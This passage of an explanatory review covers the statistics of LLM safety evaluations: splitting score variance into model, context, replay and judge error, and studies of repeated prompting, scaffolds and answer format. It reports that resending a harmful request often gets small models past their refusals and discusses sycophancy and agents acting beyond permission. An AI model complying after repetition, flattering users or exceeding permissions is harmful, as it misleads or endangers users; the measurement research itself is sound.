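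Narrow questions reduce these errors. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked their judge which of two written actions a piece of advice recommended, not whether the advice was good. They checked 100 of its decisions by hand and agreed with all of them, though by the 3/*n* rule that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 3 percent. *AgentHabit* gave its judge a harder task, assigning one of several labels for each of 23 kinds of behavior. The chosen judge matched the majority of human graders 83.5 percent of the time. Different judges also agreed with each other less (a coefficient of 0.72) than each agreed with itself (0.85).

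### What the judge can see

A judge's grade also depends on which parts of the transcript it receives. Some behaviors are hard to define without the model's chain of thought. In OpenAI's simulations of deployment, one category was factual claims that the chain of thought contradicted. A reader who saw only the reply could not tell whether a false statement was a mistake or contradicted the model's own reasoning.

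These measurements depend on the model writing down its reasoning. If a new version writes down less of its reasoning, the judge will find fewer contradictions, and the measured rate of deception will fall even if the model deceives users just as often. Two models that differ only in how much they write before replying could also appear to differ in honesty. Comparisons across models or versions should therefore report how much reasoning each one produced and include some measures that need only the reply and the record of the model's actions.

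Giving a judge more to read may also change its grades for reasons unrelated to the behavior. *MARO* cites work in which judges that could inspect an agent's intermediate steps agreed better with people, but also work in which irrelevant labels in the judge's instructions changed its verdicts, usually without the judge mentioning them. *MARO* reports finding no earlier study that kept the final answer fixed and varied only whether the judge saw the steps leading up to it. Researchers could easily run this experiment on stored conversations by having the same judge grade each transcript several times with the reasoning and several times without it, then having people read the cases in which the verdict changes.

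## Splitting the variation into model, context and chance

When one judge grades the same transcript several times, the spread of its grades shows how much of the variation in scores comes from grading. Researchers can measure the other sources the same way, by repeating one step and holding the rest fixed. They give several models the same contexts and replay each context several times with each model. Each score then belongs to a known model, context and replay, and standard statistical methods can divide the variance among the three.

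### The parts of a score

Suppose a judge scores replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The score of one reply is a sum:

*X* = *μ* + *M* + *C* + *MC* + *R*

- *μ* is the grand mean, the average score over all models, contexts and replays.
- *M* is the model effect, the difference between this model's average and the grand mean.
- *C* is the context effect, the amount by which this context raises or lowers the scores of models in general.
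- *MC* is the model-by-context interaction, the extra amount by which this context raises or lowers this particular model's score.
- *R* is replay noise, the difference between this reply and the average of all the replies the model would give to this context.

If the grand mean is 40, a reply might score 46 for the following reasons. The model is slightly more sycophantic than most (+2). The user is upset, and most models soften their answers for upset users (+6). This model softens them more than others do (+5). The random draws produced a rather blunt reply (−7).

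Each term is a departure from an average, so in a random sample of models and contexts the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. Suppose the variances are 4 for the model, 30 for the context, 16 for the interaction and 50 for replay noise, a total of 100. Differences between the models' averages then account for 4 percent of the variance in single replies. Two replies from the same model to different contexts would correlate at 0.04. Replies from two different models to the same context would correlate at 0.30, and two replies from the same model to the same context at 0.50.

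Each component has a different remedy. If most of the variance comes from contexts that affect every model, switching to another model will not help much. A large interaction between model and context means this model has its own weak spots, which further training might fix. If replay noise dominates, a product could generate several replies and have a checker choose among them.

A developer who tests only one model cannot separate the context effect from the interaction, because a context that makes every model flatter the user looks the same as one that affects only this model. The developer can still use replays to separate the sum of the two (46) from chance (50).

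Judge error adds one more term, *J*, which can't be separated from *R* unless the researcher grades each reply more than once. If a judge's grades of identical text have a variance of 10, real differences between replies account for only 40 of the 50. *The Instability of Safety* includes such a check. At temperature 0, many of its prompts produced five identical replies, so any disagreement among their labels had to come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, but to 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Judge error therefore explains at least 9 of the 81 prompts on which Qwen seemed to change its decision.

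Regrading does not reveal a judge's consistent preferences, which affect the other terms instead. General strictness changes *μ*, a preference for one model's style is counted in *M*, and a dislike of some topic is counted in *C*.

### What studies of people leave mixed together

This equation draws on two older theories. One is latent state-trait theory, which the psychologist Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed from the observation that people always answer a questionnaire in some situation. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* sets out the definitions. A person's latent trait is their expected score averaged over situations, and their latent state is their expected score in one particular situation. The difference between the two is the state residual. Whatever still separates the actual score from the latent state is measurement error:

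score = trait + state residual + error

Consistency is the trait's share of the variance, and occasion specificity is the state residual's share. As *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* explains, the two add up to reliability. In the sycophancy example, consistency is 0.04, occasion specificity is (30 + 16) / 100 = 0.46, and reliability is 0.50.

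A researcher can estimate a model's latent state by replaying the context and averaging the scores, whereas for a person that average is only hypothetical.

What a study repeats determines how finely it can divide the total variance of 100. In a diary study, everyone meets different situations, so the simplest analysis separates only the variance between people (4) from the variance within them (96). If everyone goes through the same situations once, the analysis can also separate the variance due to situations (30). The remaining 66 combines interaction and error, and the study must replay the situations to separate the interaction (16) from the error (50).

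Studies of models have the same limitation when they skip the replays. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of elementary school math lessons. They split the error in the ratings among lessons, rating items, models and prompts. Because they had only one score for each combination, they could not separate the interaction of all four from random noise.

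Latent state-trait studies partly solve the problem by asking people several questions at each moment. They count what the answers have in common as state and the rest as error, so a passing worry that affects all the answers still counts as state. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* points out that when a study does not control the situations, the state residual also combines a situation's effect on everyone with one person's particular reaction to it.

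Asking several questions would work even less well for models. Having a judge grade one reply on five criteria can't replace generating five replies, because all five grades depend on the same random draws, so most of the replay noise would look like a response to the context.

Harry and colleagues attributed 74 percent of the variance in their Reddit data to "state", but they estimated state and error together. The same calculation would attribute 96 percent of the variance in the sycophancy scores to state, although more than half of that is chance. Harry and Feng later acknowledged that the Reddit figure includes measurement noise and gave noise its own term.

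### How to spend 250 replies

The other source of the equation is generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The theory concerns how well a score obtained under particular conditions represents the average over all the conditions a researcher would accept. A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D-study, then uses them to predict how reliable other designs would be.

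Suppose a G-study gives ten models the same 50 contexts and replays each context five times per model. The researcher works outward from the replays:

1. The variance among the five replies in each set, averaged over all the sets, estimates replay noise at 50.
2. The researcher averages each set of five and subtracts the effects of its model and its context. What remains has a variance of 16 + 50/5 = 26. Subtracting the 10 that comes from replay noise leaves 16 for the interaction.
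3. The averages of the 50 contexts have a variance of 30 + 16/10 + 50/50 = 32.6. Subtracting 2.6 leaves 30 for context.
4. The averages of the ten models have a variance of 4 + 16/50 + 50/250 = 4.52. Subtracting 0.52 leaves 4 for model.

Estimates from real data would differ from these values, and the model component would be the least certain because it comes from only ten averages. Even if the variance of those averages were exactly 4.52, the 95 percent interval for the model component would run from about 1.6 to 14.5.

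The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in the models' averages that reflects lasting differences between models. When all models answer the same contexts, it is:

coefficient = model / (model + interaction / contexts + replay noise / replies)

"Contexts" and "replies" are the numbers of each per model. The context component is missing because a hard context lowers or raises every model's score alike and does not change their order. With 250 replies per model, three designs give:

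One context, 250 replays: 4 / (4 + 16/1 + 50/250) = 4 / 20.2 = 0.20

50 contexts, 5 replays each: 4 / (4 + 16/50 + 50/250) = 4 / 4.52 = 0.88

250 contexts, 1 reply each: 4 / (4 + 16/250 + 50/250) = 4 / 4.264 = 0.94

All three designs average 250 replies, so each reduces replay noise to 0.2, but they differ in how well they average out the interaction. Replaying one context 250 times measures very precisely how each model behaves in that context, but it gives little evidence of which model is more sycophantic in general.

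Ranking models is a different task from measuring how sycophantic a model is. If a sample of contexts happens to include too many upset users, every model's score will be too high. The ranking survives, but a comparison with a fixed safety threshold does not. The coefficient for absolute levels, called the dependability coefficient, therefore adds the context component to the error. For the 50-context design:

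4 / (4 + 30/50 + 16/50 + 50/250) = 4 / 5.12 = 0.78

The same loss affects rankings when each model answers different contexts, since a model may look worse only because it drew harder ones. Comparing models on their own live traffic therefore takes more data than running them all on the same openings. In the 50-context design, sharing the contexts cuts the error variance of the difference between two models from 2.24 to 1.04. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. By Miller's formula, the paired comparison halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores are equally variable and correlate at 0.5 across the questions.

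| 250 replies per model | Ranking models | Judging absolute levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 context, 250 replays | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 50 contexts, 5 replays | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 125 contexts, 2 replays | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 250 contexts, 1 reply | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The best design for ranking collects only one reply from each model per context, so it cannot separate the interaction from chance. Two replies are enough to do so, and they lower the ranking coefficient only from 0.94 to 0.92. More replies make sense when contexts are expensive to prepare, for example because someone has to rebuild the files and tools of a coding task. For a fixed budget, the best number of replies per model in each context is √((replay noise / interaction) × (cost of a context / cost of one reply from every model)). If replay noise is 50, the interaction is 16, and preparing a context costs eight times as much as one reply from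 every model in the panel, the best number is √(50/16 × 8) = 5.

### Consistent in one setting

Very consistent results from repeated runs can give a false impression of reliability. In the one-context design, the models' averages would hardly change if the researcher ran all 250 replays again. If the interaction counts as signal, the coefficient is (4 + 16) / 20.2, or 0.99. That is correct for the claim that the models differ in this one context. Generalizability theory calls such a context fixed, because the researcher does not intend to generalize beyond it. If the context is instead a random sample from many, the coefficient is 0.20.

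Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulates data in which three models grade 120 written requests by language learners, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. Because the models are the graders, differences between them count as error. Repeated runs of a single model with a single wording agreed at 0.91 to 0.94 on a standard index. But the generalizability coefficient of one such run was only 0.74 once the choice of model and wording counted as error. Five runs of the same model and wording raised the coefficient to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two wordings gave 0.88.

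These numbers show what a D-study is for, but they follow from the variances Kishore put into the simulation, so they are not evidence about any real model. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, proposes the same kind of calculation for deciding whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both.

Repetition also has diminishing returns when the goal is to estimate one model's average. Miller imagines a test with right and wrong answers on which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Chance then accounts for two thirds of the variance in single answers. Asking every question twice reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. Unlimited repetition would reduce it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

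### Conversations that resemble each other

In samples of real use, one person's conversations resemble each other, which is another source of error. With 20 conversations per user and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.2 within users, the design effect, 1 + ICC × (conversations per user − 1), is again 4.8. A sample of 10,000 conversations from 500 such users therefore gives as much information about the model's average as about 2,080 independent conversations, and the correct standard error is 2.2 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

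Collecting more conversations from the same 500 users would help little, because the effective number of conversations cannot exceed 500 / 0.2, or 2,500. If the 10,000 conversations came from 2,000 users with five each, the effective number would be about 5,560.

Operators, the companies that build products on a model, can reduce the effective sample size more because each one accounts for so many conversations. Suppose ten operators contribute 1,000 conversations each, and conversations within an operator have a correlation of only 0.05, perhaps because they share a system prompt. The design effect is about 51, so the 10,000 conversations have an effective sample size of under 200.

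The same arithmetic applies to replays. In the sycophancy example, two replies from one model to the same context share 46 of the 96 points of variance within that model, so their correlation is 0.48. With five replays per context, the design effect is 2.9, so the 250 replies in the 50-context design are equivalent to about 86 independent replies for estimating that model's average.

Groups in real data are rarely equal in size, so analysts usually calculate clustered standard errors directly from the scores. For every pair of observations in the same group, they multiply the two deviations from the average, then add up the products. If observations in a group tend to be high or low together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied this method to tests whose questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the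 clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one, a design effect of about 9. On MGSM, which asks the same math questions in several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends reporting the number of groups and the ICC, and using corrected methods when a sample has few groups. With ten operators, listing each operator's failure rate may be more useful than a single standard error.

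### Two models with the same failure rate

Many safety outcomes are yes or no. Suppose two models each fail in 1 percent of conversations. Model A has a 1 percent chance of failing in every context. Model B fails every time in 1 percent of contexts and never in the others.

We cannot tell the two cases apart from one reply per context, however many contexts we sample, because the probability of failure in a randomly chosen context is 0.01 in both.

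Ten replays of each context do reveal the difference. For Model A, the chance of no failures in ten replies is 0.99^10, or 0.904, and the chance of exactly one is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9, or 0.091. That leaves a chance of about 0.004 of two or more. In 1,000 contexts, the expected results are:

| Failures in ten replies | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 904 contexts | 990 contexts |
| One | 91 contexts | 0 contexts |
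| Two or more | 4 contexts | 10 contexts, each failing ten times out of ten |

Both models produce about 100 failures in 10,000 replies. Model A spreads them over about 95 contexts, and Model B concentrates them in 10.

The difference matters most when people can try again. A user who sends Model A the same dangerous request ten times has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one harmful reply. With a hundred tries, the chance rises to 63 percent. Where Model B refuses, it keeps refusing however often the user repeats the request, but anyone who finds one of its bad contexts gets a harmful reply every time. Model A has no bad contexts, so its developers would have to lower the risk in every context or check every reply.

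Real models probably lie somewhere between the two. A simple measure of where is the repeat rate, *q*, the chance that a second reply fails given that the first one did. If the overall failure rate is *p*, the ICC for contexts is:

ICC = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

The ICC is 0 for Model A, where *q* equals *p*, and 1 for Model B, where *q* is 1. If a model fails in 1 percent of conversations and 30 of 100 failures recur on a second try, the ICC is 0.29. The researcher can estimate *q* by replaying only the contexts that failed, provided the judge makes few errors.

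Standard error bars can be unreliable when failures are rare. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual way of calculating them works for tests with thousands of examples but gives poor estimates of uncertainty for small ones. For example, if a model never fails in 200 independent conversations, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but under the 3/*n* rule the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent.

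### The logistic version

The sum of model, context and interaction does not work well for probabilities, because adding effects could give a failure rate below 0 or above 1. Analysts usually apply the sum to the log-odds instead, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can take any value:

log-odds of failure = *μ* + *M* + *C* + *MC*

This equation has no replay term, because the probability already describes the chance part of each outcome. To calculate an ICC, analysts imagine a continuous score behind each outcome, with a failure whenever the score crosses a threshold. In logistic regression, the random part of that score has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29. The model's share is:

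logistic ICC = model / (model + context + interaction + 3.29)

The components here are variances of log-odds. If an analysis includes only a model effect, the formula reduces to model / (model + 3.29).

For rare failures, the logistic ICC can greatly overstate how well the choice of model predicts the outcome of a single conversation. Suppose a typical model fails 1 percent of the time and the models' log-odds of failure have a variance of 1. A model one standard deviation above average then fails 2.7 percent of the time, and one a standard deviation below fails 0.4 percent. The logistic ICC is 1 / 4.29, or 0.23, but the differences between models explain only about 2 percent of the variance in actual failures, because nearly every conversation with any of these models goes well. If the typical model failed half the time, the logistic ICC would still be 0.23, but the differences between models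 would explain about 17 percent of the variance.

Both figures are correct. The logistic ICC reflects ratios, and a sevenfold difference in failure rates matters to someone choosing a model for a million users. The 2 percent describes how well the choice of model predicts what happens in one conversation. Reporting the failure rates themselves avoids the confusion.

The logistic model also fits some patterns of failure badly. It usually assumes that log-odds follow a bell curve across contexts. Model B's contexts have failure rates of exactly 0 or 1, so their log-odds are infinite, and the software will return a huge context variance or fail to converge. With one reply per context, yes-or-no data contain no information about how much a single model's failure rate varies among contexts, so replays are necessary whichever statistical model is used.

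### What repeated prompts have shown

Researchers have begun to repeat safety tests many times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrowed the idea from engineers who stress components to make them fail sooner. Broadwater ran 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, collecting three replies per prompt at temperature 0, as in an ordinary safety test, and then 100 at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

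For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures after many replies than after three. This result is less informative than it looks, because extra replies can add failures but can't remove any. A model's average failure rate has the same expected value with one reply per prompt as with a hundred. The extra replies help show which prompts fail and how often, and Broadwater found that these estimates settled after about 20 to 50 replies.

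The gap between the models depended heavily on the definition of failure. At temperature 0, Gemma gave harmful replies 5.4 percent of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3 percent, a ratio of about 4. The ratio rose to 11 when Broadwater also counted replies that failed to refuse, and fell to 2.5 when incoherent text counted too. Each model's rates come from 9,000 replies to only 90 prompts, so they are precise for those prompts but much less precise for the risk categories the prompts represent.

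A shorter paper on the same method, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), gives some evidence of concentration. With three replies per prompt, 14.4 percent of replies failed, but 82 percent of prompt-model pairs had no failures. If each model's failure rate had been the same on every prompt, about 65 percent would have had none. Failures therefore clustered in particular prompts, which resembles Model B more than Model A. However, the replies were generated at temperature 0, which makes repeated replies more alike, so the result does not show how concentrated failures would be in normal use.

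*The Instability of Safety* used more prompts and fewer replays. Erik Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four small models (7 to 12 billion weights) and ran each request 20 times across four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests had replies that switched at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Some of these changes came from the temperature settings rather than chance.

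At a temperature of 1, a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label as the majority of five replies 90.3 percent of the time. Using one reply per request would therefore give about a tenth of requests the wrong label. Larsen sorted the requests into topics by keyword and found that copyright was the least stable. For 89 percent of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 16 of Llama's 20 replies had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable.

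Replay noise therefore varies between contexts, although the sycophancy example used a single figure of 50. Larsen also calculated how many attempts someone repeating a request should expect to make before the model complied, and the median was two among the 454 combinations of request and model in which the model had fully complied at least once. This figure leaves out the many combinations in which the model never complied, and it comes from small models, so it does not show how easily repetition would defeat a leading model's safeguards.

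### Why temperature zero is not a solution

Replies to the same context often differ even at temperature 0, when the software should always take the most likely token, so this setting doesn't reliably eliminate replay noise. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different replies when prompted with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there.

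The cause is the way computers round numbers. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service. The change is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one is more likely, and everything after that token may differ.

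Other experiments support this explanation. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested models on clinical tasks and got the same reply every time at temperature 0 on a server that handled nothing else. When the check was repeated with other traffic on the server, 4 of 12 tests produced more than one reply in 20 attempts. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one prompt whose reply changed at the 58th token when the server processed eight copies together, but batches of 32 and 128 gave the original reply, so larger batches do not always cause larger differences.

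Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. In its speed test with a smaller model, this version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can choose to accept the slower speed, but those who use a model through a company's service usually don't have that option. *GYROval* quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

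Rounding affects results at higher temperatures too, because it slightly changes the probabilities the software samples from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these changes matter for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and are negligible for tokens that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. The random draws also have the most effect when no token is close to certain.

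Even if replies at temperature 0 were perfectly repeatable, they would be a poor guide to a product that runs at a higher temperature. Miller warns that lowering the temperature can turn variation between replays into variation between questions. If a model gives one answer 60 percent of the time, at temperature 0 it gives that answer every time. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this rounding triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also bias the average. If the rates are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the true average is 2/3, but the average measured at temperature 0 would be 3/4.

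The bias can hide the failures that a safety test is meant to find. If a single token decides whether Model A fails, and the unsafe token has a probability of 1 percent in every context, Model A will almost never fail at temperature 0, while Model B will fail as often as before. The two models would then be easy to tell apart, but Model A would look safe even though it would still fail in one out of a hundred conversations with users of the real product.

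Lower temperatures can also cause failures. In Broadwater's longer study, GPT-OSS-20B failed about 8 percent of the time at temperature 0 and about 3 percent at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were incoherent text, which made up 6.1 percent of all its replies. The other three models changed little. Researchers who want to know how a product behaves should therefore replay its conversations at the temperature the product uses, and measure the chance variation instead of trying to eliminate it.

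## What the decompositions have found

A complete study would take a random sample of real conversations, replay each one several times on several models, and split the variance of a behavior that matters for safety. The closest published studies each omit at least one of these steps, usually the replays or the real conversations. In their results, the model accounts for anywhere from about 1 percent to 60 percent of the variance. Much of that range arises because the calculations define total variance differently.

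### Four benchmarks, four configurations

Developers usually run safety tests on a bare model, which gets a question and answers it. Many products instead put the model inside a scaffold, software that makes several calls to the model and combines the results. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores survive that change. The study used six leading models in the versions available in February 2026, and 2,617 questions from four benchmarks:

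- **BBQ** (800 questions) tests for social bias. Some of its passages don't contain the answer, and the unbiased reply is that nobody can tell.
- **TruthfulQA** (817) asks about common misconceptions.
- **XSTest and OR-Bench** (500, counted as one benchmark) mix dangerous requests with harmless ones that look dangerous.
- **The sycophancy benchmark** (500) has users state a strong opinion and then ask for the model's view.

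Each model received the questions in four configurations. In the direct configuration, it answered with no added steps. In ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent configuration, a second copy of the model criticized the first copy's draft. In map-reduce, the model split the question into smaller ones, answered each in a separate call, and combined the answers. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 answers, each scored as safe or unsafe.

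The benchmark explained 15.1 percent of the variance in these answers, and the configuration explained 0.5 percent. Gringras also published each model's rates, and for the five models with complete data, the differences between their averages work out at about 1 percent. (Gemini 3 Pro has no usable sycophancy results, because the service had sent those questions to an older Gemini model.)

Most of the 15.1 percent comes from the sycophancy benchmark, on which only 34.5 percent of answers were safe, compared with about 74 percent overall. Each benchmark defines a safe answer differently, so that figure partly reflects how hard the test writers made their questions. An easier sycophancy test would have lowered the 15.1 percent even if every model behaved the same.

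The 0.5 percent of variance includes an effect that a company would want to know about. Map-reduce lowered the overall rate of safe answers from 75.9 to 68.6 percent, which is one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. This drop explains little of the variance in single yes-or-no answers, most of which comes from the particular question and from chance.

Averaging over models also hides large effects that run in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8, but the average change across models was only 0.4 points. A table with one row per scaffold would not show this model-by-context interaction.

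Something similar happened within BBQ. With the critic, accuracy rose slightly, from 96.8 to 98.6 percent, on passages that lacked the answer, but fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on passages that contained it. The models seem to have become more likely to answer that nobody could tell, which looks like less bias on the half of the test without answers but like a failure to read on the other half.

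Part of the map-reduce loss occurred because the question changed, not because the model became less willing to behave safely. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when the model split a question into smaller ones, it usually left out the answer options. In 150 recorded runs, half the original questions had visible options, but only 8 of the 423 smaller questions did. When Gringras put the options back for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, four models recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. As with calculator hacking in OpenAI's simulated deployments, an effect of the surrounding software had looked like a property of the model.

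Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance, which protects against choosing an analysis to suit the results. But each model answered each question only once per configuration, with the temperature at 0 for every model that allowed it, so the data cannot separate a model's reaction to a particular question from chance. The questions also come from test writers rather than users. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, built most of the testing software. Excluding Opus's results reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

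### Multiple choice against free answers

Because of the missing options, Gringras tested the format of the question directly. Five models answered 220 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. On the sycophancy questions, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7 percent with multiple choice to 53.3 percent with free answers. It rose from 79.3 to 85.0 percent on TruthfulQA and from 94.3 to 99.2 percent on BBQ. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge used for comparison, the score fell from 85.4 to 76.2 percent.

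Format therefore moved scores by roughly 5 to 20 points. Some of that movement comes from grading rather than the models' behavior, because software read the chosen letter in one format and an AI judge graded the text in the other. Gringras suggests that the sycophancy gap may arise because a multiple-choice question shows the model the flattering answer, whereas a model writing freely has to produce it. Grading rules can have large effects even within one format. If Gringras had detected refusals with a keyword search instead of a judge, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or too large.

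The size of the gap also depended on the model. These are the percentages of sycophancy questions on which each model resisted the user's opinion:

| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 |

GPT-5.2 is the least sycophantic model in one column and Opus in the other, while Llama 4 comes last in both. The ten scores can be split as in the previous section. Of a total variance of 318, the variance of the five models' averages is 190 (60 percent), the variance due to format is 96 (30 percent), and the interaction is 32 (10 percent). Sampling error inflates these components slightly, since each score summarizes 140 answers.

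The model matters most when comparing test scores, but knowing the model helps only a little in predicting a single answer. The overall rate of resisting is 43.5 percent, so a single yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.435 × 0.565, or 0.246. The variance between models is 0.019 on the same scale, which is 8 percent of the total. Both results come from the same data, and they differ because each test score averages 140 answers.

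Format can also determine whether models appear to differ. On BBQ, the best and worst models were 6.7 points apart with multiple choice and 2.5 points apart with free answers, where every model scored at least 97.5 percent. A researcher who used only free answers would probably report that models hardly differ in social bias and that the ICC for bias is close to zero.

### How much a coefficient of 0.251 can support

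Gringras also estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 (95 percent confidence interval, 0 to 0.879) for a composite safety score averaged over the four benchmarks.

The interaction between model and benchmark was the largest component in that analysis, accounting for 58.8 percent of the random variance. Models that did well on one benchmark often did poorly on another. For example, in the multiple-choice half of the format experiment, GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score of the five models and the worst BBQ score.

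A rough calculation shows how such an interaction weakens a composite. Averaging over four benchmarks divides the interaction by four, to 14.7. If nothing else counted as error, a coefficient of 0.251 would imply a model component of about 4.9 percent:

4.9 / (4.9 + 58.8/4) = 4.9 / 19.6 = 0.25

With 20 similar benchmarks instead of four, the coefficient would be 4.9 / (4.9 + 58.8/20), or 0.63. So even a small general tendency toward safety, if it exists, could be measurable with enough different tests.

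The data cannot establish whether it does, because five models are too few to estimate precisely how much models vary. If models' averages follow a bell curve, the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the variance calculated from five models to eight times that variance. At the lower end of Gringras's interval, the composite contains no information about lasting differences, and another set of benchmarks would put the models in an unrelated order. At the upper end, it ranks models about as well as the 50-context design in the previous section, which had a coefficient of 0.88.

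This interval doesn't show whether models have a stable safety trait, because its upper end is too far from zero to rule one out and its lower end isn't far enough above zero to establish one. Gringras makes a more limited claim, that nobody should approve or block a release based on one composite score, and the interval's width is enough to support that claim.

Even a true coefficient of zero would not show that models lack stable dispositions. In every setting, one model might resist flattery and show social bias, while another did the reverse. Their composites would be equal and the coefficient would be zero, yet each model would have two stable dispositions. The composite tests whether "safety" is one trait. Finding out whether sycophancy is a trait requires many sycophancy tests rather than one test each of four different things.

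### Working style across 80 models

The panel of five models is the weakest part of Gringras's coefficient. Zhao and colleagues had 80 models, though they measured different behavior. They gathered 345,667 published trajectories, or complete records of an agent's steps, from 21 benchmarks and analyzed a sample of 27,803. The agents worked on 12 kinds of task, including programming, research and customer dialogue, and ran in 50 harnesses, which, like scaffolds, are the software around the model.

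Zhao and colleagues calculated 318 features from each trajectory. An AI model labeled what the agent was doing at every step, and 211 of the features describe those labels, including how often the agent planned and how likely it was to check its work after acting. The other 107 describe the agent's language, mostly as the percentage of words in a given category, such as words expressing certainty.

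A feature had to pass three filters to count as a trait:

1. **Split-half stability.** For each combination of model and task, the researchers divided the trajectories at random into two halves and averaged the feature in each. They then correlated the two sets of averages. Half the data gives a less reliable average than all of it, so they corrected the correlation *r* to 2*r* / (1 + *r*) and required at least 0.7, which means an *r* of about 0.54.
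2. **Cross-task consistency.** They correlated the models' averages on one task with the same models' averages on another, for every pair of tasks with at least four models in common. The mean of these correlations had to reach 0.3.
3. **Discriminability.** The ICC, with models as the units, had to be at least 0.10.

Each filter removes a different kind of false trait. If a few odd trajectories produce a model's average, the two halves will give different results. If a model is unusually cautious in programming but not in research, the halves can match within each task, but the models' ranking will change between tasks. If all models plan equally often, planning may be steady but won't distinguish them.

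Only 79 of the 318 features passed all three thresholds. The other three quarters look less like traits of the model by these standards, which are not especially strict. The second threshold, a correlation of 0.3, is at the low end of the range for the ceiling that Mischel's critique made famous. Mischel's figure referred to single acts by people, whereas Zhao and colleagues correlated averages over many trajectories. Epstein's work suggests that such averages should correlate much more strongly than 0.3 if they reflect a real trait.

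Before calculating the ICC in the third filter, the researchers estimated how much each task and each harness raised or lowered a feature, and subtracted those amounts. The ICC is therefore the model's share of the remaining variation, not of all variation. The subtraction makes sense for comparing models that worked on different tasks, but it also removes much of what "context" covers. Suppose the variance in how often agents ask for clarification is 40 for the task, 20 for the harness, 5 for the model and 35 for everything else. The model's share of the total is 5 percent. After the subtraction, it is 5 / (5 + 35), or 12.5 percent, which is enough for the feature to pass the filter.

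The subtraction assumes that a task or harness affects every model equally. If one harness makes Claude models more talkative and GPT models less so, that interaction remains in the data, mostly as variation within models, where it is mixed with chance and differences between individual assignments.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the 79 features to six dimensions using factor analysis, which finds groups of features that rise and fall together. They named two dimensions that describe actions (planful and deliberate) and four that describe language (talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful models, and GPT-5.1 was the least. Newer models tended to be more planful, and planful models succeeded at their tasks more often.

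These dimensions describe working style far more than safety. The "responsible" dimension measures a pattern in an agent's choice of words, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on it. An agent could write that way while deleting files it had no permission to delete. A planful agent may be easier to supervise because it announces its steps, or it may be better at carrying out a harmful plan. The study gives good evidence that models have recognizable habits across tasks, but it did not test whether this holds for habits such as breaking rules.

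Its sample is also less natural than the phrase "in the wild" suggests. The trajectories come from benchmark runs, and the researchers took at most 30 for each combination of model, task and harness, balancing successes and failures where they could. This helps compare models, but the averages do not describe how agents typically behave in everyday use.

### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 percent

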